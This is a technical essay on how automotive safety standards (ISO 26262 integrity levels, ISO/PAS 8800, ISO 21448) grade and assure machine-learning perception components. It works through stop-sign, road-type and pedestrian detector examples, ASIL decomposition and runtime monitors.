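If preventing ghost braking is rated ASIL D, the table highly recommends a second, independent channel whose output can differ from the first's. At ASIL B, it makes no recommendation for or against one. Similarly, the testing tables highly recommend MC/DC only at ASIL D. MC/DC is the strict coverage measure that DO-178C requires only at Level A.

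The ASIL also determines how independent some reviews must be. At ASIL C, the functional safety assessor must come from outside the team that did the work. At ASIL D, the assessor must also be independent of the department responsible for the work in management, resources and release authority. This requirement is easy to apply to machine learning, because an outside assessor can examine the training data and repeat the tests.

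The standard sets numerical targets for hardware. At ASIL D, random hardware failures that could violate a safety goal must occur less than 10⁻⁸ times per hour. At ASIL B and C, the limit is ten times higher. If a million cars each drive 400 hours a year, the ASIL D target allows up to four such failures a year across the fleet.

Random hardware failures have physical causes, such as a cracked solder joint or a flipped memory cell. Unlike software faults, they have rates that engineers can estimate, and duplicating the part helps because two chips seldom fail in the same hour. Duplication doesn't help when a network mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian, because a second processor running the same network on the same image would make the same mistake. A chip that just meets the ASIL D target would fail about once in 11,000 years of continuous use, but the target doesn't count the errors of the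 network running on it, which could miss 7% of the pedestrians in front of it.

It is less clear whether such errors belong under ISO 26262. Salay and colleagues argue that a wrong output is the usual form of software failure, so the existing failure analysis can cover it. They treat defects in the training set or the network's layout as faults that developers should look for. But a detector can also be wrong because the task is hard, even when nobody has made an identifiable mistake. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) says that ISO 26262 shows how to determine and control the risk from systematic faults, such as programming errors, and from random hardware faults. The paper calls for a separate way to estimate the risk from functions that work as built but are not good enough. The SOTIF standard, ISO 21448, covers that risk.

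### How much of Part 6 still applies to a network

Even errors that do come from faulty development are hard to address with methods designed for hand-written code. Salay and colleagues reviewed the software techniques in the 2011 edition, of which they counted 75. They focused on the 34 techniques for individual components because they assumed that engineers would use machine learning only inside components and connect these with ordinary code.

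Some of these techniques work without change. A tester can try extreme inputs on a network just as on a program, or inject faults by breaking its connections. Others need adapting, such as a walk-through, in which reviewers read the code step by step. About 40% don't apply, such as a rule against using the same variable name twice, since a table of weights has no variable names. Many highly recommended techniques remain usable, but mostly at the lower ASILs, where they matter less.

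Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, tried to identify what makes the methods fail. They counted 83 methods and looked at those for verification, such as inspections, and those for testing. They gave a highly recommended method a weight of 2 and a recommended one a weight of 1, and calculated for each ASIL

share still usable = total weight of the usable methods / total weight of all the methods.

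If three methods have weights of 2, 2 and 1, for example, and one with a weight of 2 becomes unusable, the share is 3/5, or 60%. Averaged over the four ASILs, the results were:

| Situation | Verification still usable | Testing still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the model | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but people cannot interpret the model | 26% | 97% |

A pedestrian detector, like a runway detector, usually has both problems. Salay and Czarnecki don't score this combination, but a method that fails under either condition should also fail when both hold. At most about a quarter of the verification methods and half of the testing methods, by weight, would then remain usable. These shares vary little between ASILs, so requiring more of the same methods at a higher ASIL won't make up for the lost ones.

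These figures depend on the researchers' judgement of each method, and the two studies share two authors. A count, even a weighted one, is also a poor measure of how much safety each method provides. Losing a rule about variable names matters far less than losing code inspection. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018) gives inspection and structural coverage as examples of Part 6 practices that need special treatment for neural networks, and notes that the standard already makes partial exceptions for software generated from models.

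Salay and colleagues suggest several ways to make up for the losses. Developers can write partial specifications, such as a rule that a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall, and use them to reject some false alarms. At high ASILs, Salay and colleagues doubt that better training data alone could reduce the error rate enough, so they would require fault tolerance, such as two detectors with different models and training sets. Braking only when both detectors agree would reduce ghost braking, but it would also make misses more likely, because the car would not brake if either detector missed a pedestrian.

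They also propose rewriting the tables around the purpose of each method. For example, the standard could require accepted ways of making an implementation easier to understand, instead of banning repeated variable names. ISO/PAS 8800, the 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, moves further from fixed lists. It relies on a "project-specific assurance argument", as quoted in *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace* (Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2025). This flexibility makes grading harder, because an assessor can check whether a team achieved MC/DC but has to judge whether a network is understandable enough for ASIL D and not just for ASIL B.

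## ISO/PAS 8800: an argument in place of a graded checklist

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers the components that ISO 26262's tables fit badly. It applies to safety-related AI in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds, and deals mainly with machine learning. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can publish faster than a full standard.

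Developers use ISO/PAS 8800 together with ISO 26262 and usually with ISO 21448, which covers functions that are not good enough for the situation. Some AI falls outside ISO 21448 because it does not have to interpret the car's surroundings. ISO gives the example of an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance.

### What happens to the ASIL

The specification contains no hazard analysis. Carmakers do that analysis for the whole vehicle under ISO 26262. If they allocate one of the resulting safety requirements to an AI system, the requirement keeps its ASIL. According to *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025), an AI system here means any item or element that uses one or more AI models.

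Developers then have to divide the work between the two documents. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) explains that ISO 26262 still applies to the whole vehicle function, its non-AI parts, and ordinary code inside the AI system, such as code that prepares sensor data. ISO/PAS 8800 applies to the AI system as a unit and to the model inside it. The ASIL therefore still applies in full to everything around the model, including the hardware that runs it.

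For the model, clause 9 describes how to turn the allocated requirements into AI safety requirements. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists the sources for these: the functional requirements, the allocated safety requirements, a definition of the possible inputs, the safety properties the AI should have, the results of safety analyses, and any weaknesses that appear in service. Developers must justify that meeting the new requirements is enough to meet the allocated ones. If the AI system can't meet a requirement, or meets it only for some inputs, developers must report this to the engineers responsible for the surrounding system. Skoglund and colleagues note that those engineers can then restrict the operating conditions, add a different kind of sensor or build in redundancy.

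They can also assign most of the ASIL to a component other than the model. Skoglund and colleagues study a neural network that estimates the charge left in an electric car's battery. A wrong estimate could lead to overcharging and, at worst, a runaway battery fire. They add a simple conventional monitor that reads the battery's voltage and temperature and blocks the network's output when it could be dangerous. The strict safety requirement can then apply to the monitor, because simple code can meet it much more easily. But if the monitor misses some of the dangerous failures, the network keeps part of the responsibility. In their example, the network must still deal with several kinds of error, such as a reading stuck at a plausible value. Under EASA's stricter 2024 guidance, a monitor does not lower the assurance level of the learned part.

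Clause 6.1 explains how ISO 26262 applies to AI development, and Annex C analyses the gaps for machine learning. In the August 2024 draft, about one page of the annex covers Part 4 of ISO 26262, on system development, and about six cover Part 6, on software. Part 6 contains the graded tables of methods, so Annex C is the most likely place for any graded advice about models. However, the annex is "informative", ISO's term for material that developers don't have to follow.

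The requirements developers must meet are mostly in clauses 7 to 15, which Jama Software (2025) lists as normative and which cover topics from safety management to the tools used for training. The best evidence on whether these requirements change with the ASIL is a worked example that Richard Hawkins, a safety researcher at the University of York, wrote for the British standards body BSI. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) restates 29 requirements on specification, design, data and testing, and none of them has a stricter version for a higher ASIL.

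Two of the 29 bring in the ASIL indirectly. One requires developers to satisfy ISO 26262 for random hardware failures and conventional design faults. The other requires them to derive test cases using an appropriate combination of methods from Part 6, such as testing values at the edges of the permitted range. But the word "appropriate" leaves the choice of methods to the developer, whatever the ASIL.

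### Why ISO chose an argument

In the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800, ISO says that "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" for the process or the product that would make the remaining risk acceptably low. The reasons it gives are that AI has too many applications with different safety requirements and that the technology is changing too quickly. Developers therefore have to construct an assurance argument for each project, consisting of safety claims and the evidence for them.

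The first reason is weak by itself, because conventional software also has a huge range of uses, from airbags to rear lights, and ISO 26262 still applies the same tables to all of it. The second is stronger, because a committee can list methods by ASIL only if it has some idea which methods work, and much of that experience is missing for neural networks. A premature list could require expensive work that adds little safety, and the car industry would have to follow it until the next edition.

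### A stop-sign detector, step by step

Hawkins's example is a network that finds road signs in camera images for an automated vehicle. Conventional code first cleans up each image. The network then draws a box around each sign and labels its type. Other software combines these results with information from other sources to decide what the car should do.

The safety requirements start from a permitted number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles, which comes from an analysis under ISO 26262. Hawkins gives no figure, so suppose that it is one miss and the car passes 500 stop signs in that distance. It may then miss one sign in 500. The network gets many chances at each sign, because a car at 50 km/h takes nearly six seconds to cover 80 metres. At ten images a second, that makes more than 50 images. After considering the frame rate and braking distance, Hawkins arrives at three requirements:

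- SR1: within 80 metres, detect a stop sign in the correct place in 95% of images.
- SR2: where there is no stop sign, avoid reporting one, with a threshold of 99% per image.
- SR3: place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

SR1 doesn't specify how the errors are distributed. If the network misses 5% of the images of every sign, the car will probably stop at all of them. If it misses every image of one sign in 20 and no images of the rest, it still satisfies SR1, but the car drives past 25 signs per 1,000 miles instead of one. It would be safer to set the requirement per sign than per image.

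In SR2, Hawkins writes that the network shall not detect a sign "with a probability > 99% per frame", which could be read as allowing false alarms in almost every image. He presumably means that it must avoid false detections in at least 99% of frames. At ten images a second, that still permits up to 360 false detections an hour, so the rest of the system has to filter them out, for instance by checking a map.

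#### From safety requirements to a test score

Machine learning engineers don't usually measure detectors in missed signs per mile or metres of error. Hawkins therefore converts the three requirements into a score called mean average precision (mAP), which must be at least 0.90. He calls this MLR1. To calculate the score, testers need two fractions. Precision is the share of the network's detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real signs that it finds. Moving the confidence threshold trades recall for precision, and average precision is the area under the curve that plots one against the other:

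AP = ∫₀¹ p(r) dr,

where p(r) is the precision at recall r. The mean is taken over the types of sign, so for stop signs alone, mAP equals AP.

A detection counts as correct only if its box matches the true box well enough. Testers measure this by dividing the area where the boxes overlap by the total area they cover. If two boxes 40 pixels square are offset by 10 pixels horizontally, they overlap on 1,200 pixels and cover 2,000 in total, so the score is 0.6.

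Hawkins says that developers have to justify that the 0.90 threshold satisfies all three safety requirements, but meeting it doesn't guarantee even the first. Suppose a network finds 90% of the stop signs, never raises a false alarm, and can't find the remaining 10% at any confidence threshold. Its precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.9 and zero beyond that, so its average precision is exactly 0.90. It passes MLR1 but fails SR1, which requires 95% recall, unless the test images are harder than the ones SR1 covers. Meeting a threshold of 0.95 would at least show that the network could reach 95% recall, though perhaps with too many false alarms.

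The position requirement is also hard to convert. If the system judges distance from the size of the box, a box that is 10% too small in width and height makes a sign at 80 metres appear about 89 metres away, although the overlap score is still fairly high at 0.81. To keep the error within 1.2 metres, the box's width would have to be accurate to about 1.5%. Hawkins recognises that developers have to calculate real distances from the images before they can rely on the overlap score.

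#### The data

A second machine learning requirement, MLR2, extends the 0.90 score across the conditions in which the car will drive. Hawkins lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obstruction of the sign and damage to it. He then writes five data requirements and describes how developers could meet them:

| Data requirement | How the example meets it |
|---|---|
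| DR1: Images resemble those from the car's own camera | A different camera with comparable performance and the same resolution |
| DR2: Only signs found on UK roads | Developers remove irrelevant signs from images taken in Germany |
| DR3: Each box contains the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | Training for the people who label images, and random checks |
| DR4: Equal numbers of every UK road sign | Developers merge rare wildlife warnings into one class and discard surplus speed-limit signs |
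| DR5: Samples of every viable combination of conditions | Synthetic images fill the gaps |

The last two rows are less convincing than the others. Removing German signs does not add signs that exist only in Britain, so the data cannot contain equal numbers of every British sign. For DR5, the listed conditions make 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. The collection has about 52,000 images in 43 classes, or roughly 1,200 per class. Even if only three-quarters of the combinations are viable, each class has less than one real image per combination.

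Developers therefore have to add artificial rain, fog and glare to images, some of it made with generative AI. Hawkins has people check random samples of these images. This is sensible, but an image can look realistic to a person and still differ from a real camera image in ways that affect a network's output.

#### The evidence and the argument

The developers save time and computing power by retraining a network previously used in an automated truck. They produce many candidates and keep those that meet MLR1 and MLR2 on the internal test data. They then choose the model with the best trade-off between missed signs and false alarms and record their reasons in a log.

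A separate group prepares the final verification data, with extra images of difficult cases such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. The chosen model meets the required score until artificial haze reaches 0.5 on the test's scale. Under Hawkins's standard, the network should do no worse in fog than a competent human driver, so somebody still has to establish how a driver would perform at the same level of haze. If the network does worse than the driver in thick fog, the carmaker could bar the vehicle from operating in those conditions.

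The completed argument has five steps: the safety requirements follow from the vehicle analysis, the machine learning requirements capture them, the data fit those requirements, the chosen model meets them in development, and independent tests confirm that it does. A reviewer who notices that a score of 0.90 does not ensure 95% detection can tell that the second step fails. With a checklist, the reviewer might only have confirmed that the developers had set a performance threshold. Even with the argument, though, a reviewer has to do the calculation to find the error.

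Hawkins's illustrative example covers a single pass through a process that real developers would repeat many times. They might well find and correct these problems on a later pass.

### Where a higher ASIL would have mattered

Hawkins does not mention an ASIL anywhere in the example. If nobody is watching the road, missing a stop sign when another car is crossing could be fatal and hard to prevent, which gives S3 and C3. By the sum rule, it would be ASIL B if this situation is rare (E2) and ASIL D if it is common (E4). This is what would change:

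| Step | Effect of ASIL D instead of ASIL B |
|---|---|
| Image preparation code | Stricter methods from Part 6, including MC/DC |
| Hardware | A failure-rate target ten times stricter |
| System design | A stronger recommendation for a second, independent channel |
| SR1 to SR3 | Stricter only if the vehicle analysis permits fewer errors |
| Data requirements | No set change |
| Model selection and tests | No set change, though an assessor may expect more evidence |
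| Assessment | An assessor independent of the department responsible |

The rows with no set change are those about the network itself. To show with 95% confidence that the car misses no more than one stop sign in 500, the developers need about 1,500 independent signs without a miss. Hawkins sets aside a fifth of the images in each class for internal tests, or about 240 per class. Even if the network got all of these right, the 95% upper bound on its error rate would be about 1.2% per image. That may be enough for SR1, but it is weak evidence of how many signs the network misses in every image. None of the 29 requirements sets a minimum number of tests for ASIL B or ASIL D.

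The ASIL can't supply the permitted number of misses either, because for software it determines how rigorous the work must be, not a failure rate. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that somebody has already used ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to convert the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. According to the paper, those standards do not provide that conversion for Level 3 cars, in which the driver may stop watching the road. Hawkins's example has the same gap, since everything in it depends on a permitted number of misses that he does not derive.

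### Grading by use and technology

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report covering all industries, takes a different approach and grades AI on two scales. One of them, the usage level, describes the task the AI performs. At levels A1 and A2, the AI is part of a safety-related system, and at A1 it can also make decisions automatically. At level B, engineers use AI only to develop the system. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, and at level D the rest of the design prevents it from doing so. *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023) lists the draft of this report as the general counterpart to the car industry's documents.

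The technology class describes how far engineers can show that the AI is safe. In Class I, existing safety standards are enough. In Class II, engineers can identify other methods to cover what those standards don't. In Class III, nobody has yet identified an adequate set of methods.

The stop-sign detector would be at A1, because the car acts on its output without human confirmation. It probably belongs in Class II, since Hawkins replaces the checks that don't work for neural networks with evidence about data and performance. Someone who doubts that this evidence is sufficient would put it in Class III.

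ISO drew on the report when writing ISO/PAS 8800, but chose not to use the classes and levels explicitly. ISO says only that the specification covers uses corresponding to A1, A2 and C, and that ISO 26262 is enough for some AI, which corresponds to Class I.

That is a missed opportunity, because the technology class measures something that the ASIL leaves out. Two components can both be ASIL D even if one is a small formula that engineers can check completely and the other is a network with millions of weights. A carmaker could combine the two grades in a rule, such as one that bars Class III components from carrying ASIL C or D requirements. EASA's cap on criticality does something similar without a separate grade for technology. The difficulty is deciding where Class II ends, because an assessor has to judge whether the available methods are good enough, which is also the hardest question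 in an assurance argument.

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and ISO have since worked on a successor, TS 22440, intended to turn the report's guidance into requirements.

### Checklist or argument

The case against a checklist is that many of its items would not work. exida (2025), a safety certification company, lists traditional techniques that engineers cannot apply directly to typical AI models, such as tracing each requirement to the part of the program that implements it. Salay and Czarnecki's weighted counts suggest that most of Part 6's verification methods are unusable for a typical perception network. A team could complete every applicable item and still have little idea whether its detector was safe.

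The idea of replacing the checklist predates the specification. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) argues that the usual approach, in which rules set an integrity level that determines the measures, can hardly be adopted for machine learning. It proposes that developers select measures for each case and argue that these are sufficient. The project team behind the paper discussed this proposal with experts from industry, German accident insurers and standards committees.

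Joyce and colleagues, who work for the consultancy Critical Systems Labs, recommend ISO/PAS 8800 as an interim solution for aerospace, rail and nuclear power. They say that most of it is not specific to cars, and that it does more than patch a conventional standard to accommodate AI. Consultants who help to write such safety arguments have an interest in their success, but the point about cars is fair, because Hawkins's steps would need few changes for a detector that reads railway signals.

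With a checklist, everyone knows in advance what to produce, so a supplier of an ASIL D component can price the work before signing a contract. With an argument, one assessor might accept 1,500 test signs and another might ask for 15,000. The developers also choose which evidence to present, and they have an incentive to choose the favourable part. An experienced assessor can correct for this, but few people yet have much experience with both machine learning and car safety.

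Frequent updates make the argument harder to review. Joyce and colleagues expect the time between software changes to shrink from years to months or even weeks. Clause 14 of the specification calls for re-evaluating the argument periodically, and retraining a network can invalidate the evidence gathered for its previous version. If a thorough review takes six weeks and a new model arrives every four, the reviewers fall further behind with each release. Fixed thresholds would help because developers could rerun the same tests automatically.

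ISO could keep the argument and still grade parts of it. It could require more test data, greater confidence or more independent reviewers at a higher ASIL without knowing the best training method. If it required no more than one miss in 500 at 95% confidence for ASIL B, developers would need the 1,500 error-free tests mentioned above. If it required no more than one in 5,000 at 99% confidence for ASIL D, they would need about 23,000. These figures are somewhat arbitrary, but so are the steps between DO-178C's levels, and developers would at least know what to aim for. They would still need the argument to show that the tests represent the conditions on the road, since all 23,000 images could have been collected on sunny days.

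### The next edition

ISO has already decided to replace the specification. It recorded a decision to revise it in February 2026. In March it abandoned a proposal for another publicly available specification, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*, and on 7 October it registered two projects for full International Standards instead. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will contain definitions and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* will contain general requirements for any AI technology. Later parts can add more detailed requirements for particular methods, such as machine learning.

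More worked examples should also follow. Work on a technical report began in June 2026, according to *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. If the examples include the same function at two ASILs, they could help assessors agree on how much more evidence the higher one needs.

The scope statements for the new standards do not mention ASILs. But the plan for detailed later parts suggests that ISO expects to set at least some of the requirements it considered impossible to set in 2024. Those parts would be the natural place to grade them. Both projects are at the first stage after registration, so carmakers will probably have to rely on the ungraded version for several years.

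## A driver-assistance detector rated below every integrity level

Some learned components are used in cars on the road without any ASIL. In February 2026, four engineers at the chip maker Qualcomm described one in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*. Their example is hands-off driving, which steers the car while the driver watches the road. They call this feature Level 2+, an informal name for the more capable Level 2 systems.

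The feature should work only on certain roads, such as divided motorways with clear lane markings. A learned perception module combines data from several sensors to detect whether the car is on such a road, and the car offers hands-off driving only if the module detects that it is. Suppose the car is on an ordinary road close to a motorway, and the module wrongly places it on the motorway. The car offers hands-off driving and the driver accepts. The car then computes a wrong path, leaves its lane and hits another vehicle.

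### How the module got its rating

The engineers rated this unintended activation S2 (severe injuries), E2 (a rare situation) and C2 (normally controllable). The ratings sum to 6, one short of ASIL A, so the result is QM. They also argued that the hazard is not safety relevant because the driver "is responsible for ensuring safe ODD activation".

Raising any of the three ratings by one step would give ASIL A, and two of them look too low. The engineers' own analysis of causes includes a collision with oncoming traffic, and a head-on crash at speed can easily kill, which suggests S3. A driver with both hands off the wheel may also have too little time to correct the steering, which suggests C3. Both changes together would raise the sum to 8, which is ASIL B.

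The argument about responsibility is even weaker. The engineers point out that drivers may not know which road conditions the feature needs. Such a driver will reasonably take the car's offer as a sign that the road is suitable, so a mistaken offer misleads the person who is supposed to catch the mistake.

### Harm without a fault

This car may have no failed chips or bugs in its code, only a network trained on too few roads that run beside motorways. The current Part 9 of ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), excludes "nominal performance" from its scope, meaning how well a system works when nothing is broken. Even an ASIL D rating would mostly have added stricter code checks and more reliable hardware, and a poor detector could meet those requirements if it were implemented flawlessly.

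The safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) covers this gap. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) defines it as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by "functional insufficiencies". These can be in the specification, for example if nobody decided what the car should do where two roads run side by side, or in performance, for example if the camera cannot tell the two roads apart in low sun. The low sun is then a triggering condition, which turns a hidden weakness into dangerous behaviour. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road. It excludes cyberattacks, deliberate abuse and well-understood functions such as airbags.

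ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers can test the known hazardous scenarios and change the design, but they have to search for the unknown ones and estimate the remaining risk. Unknown scenarios are especially troublesome for a learned component because nobody can tell from its weights which scenes will cause errors.

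SOTIF has no grade like the ASIL. Developers rate severity and controllability, and if both are above zero, they must set an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk. They don't consider exposure in this first step. A hazard with no ASIL under ISO 26262 can therefore still need an acceptance criterion under ISO 21448. The criterion might be that the function is at least as safe as a competent driver, or that it prevents more harm than it causes. Developers then turn it into targets for simulation, track tests and road tests.

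Oddly, the two standards treat the same mistake differently depending on its cause. If the module misjudges the road because its training data were too limited, ISO 21448 requires its developers to assess the remaining risk. If the cause is a bug in the code that prepares the images, ISO 21448 does not apply, and ISO 26262 requires only ordinary quality practice. The Qualcomm engineers note that much of the hardware and software supporting such networks is rated QM.

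Other researchers try to bring poor performance into the usual safety analysis. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) identifies hazards for each limitation of a perception network and assigns ASILs to them. This makes the limitations visible, but the ASILs still lead to methods designed for faults. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) gives insufficient performance its own place in a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that can cause an accident, and assigns it a probability budget. This is more useful for a network because developers can compare its measured error rate with the budget.

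### Nine requirements for a QM component

The Qualcomm engineers keep the QM rating and add safety requirements from another direction. They assume, without measuring it, that the remaining risk is too high, and then derive nine requirements using ISO/PAS 8800. The main ones are:

| Source | What the module or car must do |
|---|---|
| SOTIF requirement | Combine satellite positioning, camera and radar |
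| Desired safety properties | Classify at least 99% of situations correctly, with at most one false classification in ten hours |
| Safety analysis | Compute a confidence score five times a second; below 0.80, alert the driver and begin to slow down |
| Known weaknesses | Check the sensors every ten minutes; slow to 10 km/h if the position drifts by more than 3 metres in 30 seconds |
| Measures inside and outside the car | Reduce speed if a sensor drops out and confidence falls; update the map every 24 hours |

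These requirements are much more specific than "ordinary quality practice", and a tester could check most of them. But the two halves of the requirement in the second row differ greatly in strictness. If the module classifies the road five times a second, it makes 180,000 classifications in ten hours. An accuracy of 99% allows 1,800 errors in that time, while the other half of the requirement allows one.

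Even one error in ten hours may be too many. The engineers' example of an acceptance criterion allows at most one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, one error in ten hours is one error per 1,000 km. If every permitted error wrongly placed the car on a motorway, the driver and the rest of the system would have to keep 999 out of 1,000 errors from becoming undesired events. Drivers who trust the car's offers are unlikely to catch many of them. Testing the criterion is realistic, since showing with 95% confidence that it is met takes about three million kilometres without an event, or 30,000 km for each of a hundred cars.

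Slowing to 10 km/h is also a doubtful safeguard on a motorway, because following traffic may run into the car. The engineers list some kinds of unwanted deceleration among typical ASIL D hazards. A safeguard for a QM module could therefore introduce a hazard of the highest grade, and the hazard analysis would have to start again.

The confidence score has a different weakness because it comes from the module that made the mistake. A network that has learned the wrong cues can assign high confidence to a wrong output. The engineers present their requirements as a proof of concept and report no tests of them.

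### Splitting a requirement in two

The module got its QM rating from the hazard analysis. Developers can also obtain a low grade by design, through ASIL decomposition, in which they give the same safety requirement to two independent parts of the system. Each part may then have a lower ASIL than the original. The first edition of Part 9 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2011) permits three splits for ASIL D: C(D) with A(D), B(D) with B(D), or D(D) with QM(D). The letter in brackets is the original grade.

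When a requirement is split in two, the levels of the parts add up to the original level, counting QM as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4. Developers may also split a requirement more than once. An ASIL D requirement can become two at B and then four at A, but all four parts must be independent of each other.

ISO attaches several conditions:

- Each part must satisfy the original requirement by itself.
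- The parts must be sufficiently independent. Two copies of the same software generally are not.
- If one part performs the function and the other guards it, the guard should get the higher ASIL.
- The targets for random hardware failures stay the same.
- A part that selects or switches between the channels generally keeps the original ASIL.

The second edition replaced this text in 2018 and added guidance on failures with a common cause. People who helped develop the standard had already warned in *ASIL Decomposition* (2013) that some companies were applying the method in ways not fully consistent with its intent.

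SMIRK's pedestrian detector must not make the car brake hard for nothing. If this requirement were rated ASIL D, it could be split between two components. A neural network that looks for pedestrians in the camera image and requests braking would get QM(D). A conventional program that blocks the request unless a separate radar has found something solid in the car's path would get D(D). *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) says that once developers have analysed and removed the causes of failure that the two components share, they can treat the network as not safety-related, while the monitoring program takes over the network's original grade.

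This split is more attractive than B(D) and B(D) because a network at ASIL B would have to satisfy the software methods of ISO 26262, many of which don't work for networks. A network at QM is exempt from them, at least formally.

The same radar check doesn't help when the network misses a pedestrian, and it can add misses by blocking correct requests. If the radar fails to register one pedestrian in 50, it blocks 2% of the network's correct requests. A monitor against misses would have to find pedestrians by itself, since each part must satisfy the original requirement alone. The carmaker would hardly need the network if conventional code could do that reliably.

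### When both parts fail on the same scenes

Suppose a driverless car has two pedestrian detectors and brakes if either one sees somebody. Each misses about 1% of pedestrians. If their misses are independent, both miss the same person once in 10,000 encounters. But some encounters are harder than others, for example those with people in dark clothes on a wet night:

| Encounters | Share of total | Missed by each detector | Missed by both |
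|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 0.5% | 0.0025% |
| Hard | 1% | 50% | 25% |
| All | 100% | about 1% | about 0.25% |

The car now misses one pedestrian in 400. The second detector should have cut the misses by a factor of 100, but cuts them by a factor of four. In general,

P(both miss) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ + Cov(*m*₁, *m*₂),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the average miss rates, and *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the miss rates in a particular kind of scene. The covariance measures how far the two rise and fall together. Here the product is 0.0001 and the covariance is about 0.0024, so nearly all the danger comes from the term that disappears if the detectors are independent.

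Improving one detector can leave the risk to pedestrians almost unchanged. If the second detector became perfect in ordinary encounters, its miss rate would halve, but the car would still miss one pedestrian in 400. The example also assumes that the two detectors' misses are independent within the hard encounters. If both missed exactly the same people there, the car would miss one in 200.

A higher ASIL for the monitor does not solve this problem, because it gives more confidence that the monitor's code and hardware work as designed, and a correctly built sensor can still perform poorly in fog. The monitor therefore has the same SOTIF gap. *Extension and Application of ASIL-Decomposition and related DFA for AD systems* (2019) proposes extending the analysis of dependent failures to such technological shortcomings in sensors and perception. That would help, but it requires data on scenes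 that are hard for both parts, and these scenes are rare.

Independence may also change during a journey, since a camera and a radar may fail separately in clear weather but together in heavy snow. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) cites earlier work in which a vehicle verifies the independence and diversity of its subsystems while running. A car could slow down or hand over control when it can no longer rely on its subsystems being independent.

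More formal designs rest on the same assumption. In a Simplex architecture, a simple verified controller can take over from a complex one. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the idea by letting the verified safety layer use some information from the machine learning layer, such as which lane an obstacle is in. The paper proves that the system keeps its safety guarantee if the functions are independent, and assumes that the safety layer never fails within its verified domain. It gives lane detection and obstacle detection as an example of independent functions, because neither uses the other's output. But both use the same sensor inputs, so glare could disrupt both. Even if the proof is correct, carmakers still have to show that its assumptions hold on the road.

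### What aviation allows

The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military aircraft, advises that "as far as practicable, system design choices should reduce the criticality" of AI components. Its notice *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) is guidance for systems that affect an aircraft's flight path, propulsion or safety features. One way to reduce criticality is to add safety monitors, built with traditional techniques, that keep the whole system's behaviour within bounds.

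The Authority's reasons are practical. AI differs from ordinary software mainly in its low-level requirements and how to verify them, and the Authority cannot yet prescribe a solution without relying on the architecture. It also considers testing AI in all foreseeable conditions infeasible. Even with the monitor, developers still have to demonstrate the AI's performance with confidence that matches the risk. For systems that keep adapting in uncrewed aircraft, the Authority mentions safety nets, manual overrides and "kill" switches.

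EASA also accepts monitors with a conventional backup, but its ban on reductions means that a good monitor cannot move a level B network down to level C, where EASA would consider the network. The British advice would let the developer argue for the lower level and seek the Military Aviation Authority's agreement. The Authority recommends EASA's paper as a source for applicants but does not mention this difference.

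The pedestrian example shows why EASA might refuse to give credit for an added detector or monitor. Moving from level B to level C relaxes the failure target by a factor of 100. The second detector would have reduced misses by that factor if its misses were independent of the first detector's, but it reduced them only by a factor of four. A regulator who cannot measure how much the misses overlap has good reason to give no credit. But the refusal also covers monitors that barely depend on the scene, such as one that rejects any suggested altitude above the aircraft's limit, and seems too strict for them.

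### Whether the monitor has to learn too

The split is attractive because it concentrates the hardest assurance work on a small program that engineers know how to verify. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes limiting the parts that need high trust as a common approach in complex systems. Without the split, carmakers might have to wait years for agreed ways to assure a network at ASIL D, and drivers would meanwhile go without functions that prevent accidents.

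Simple monitors can also catch some perception errors. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) tested one, called FAME, in 100 challenging simulated scenarios. The network made 31 errors without any warning, and the monitor caught 29 of them. In one case, the car turned into low sun and a nearby pedestrian vanished from the network's output. The monitor flagged the error because people do not disappear from the middle of a scene. It raised no false alarms in 100 normal scenarios.

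These are good results from a small test. With 31 errors, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is about 79% to 99%, and with 100 normal scenarios, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3%. The paper attributes the two missed errors to a gap in the monitor's specification. A rule about vanishing pedestrians also cannot help someone the network never detected.

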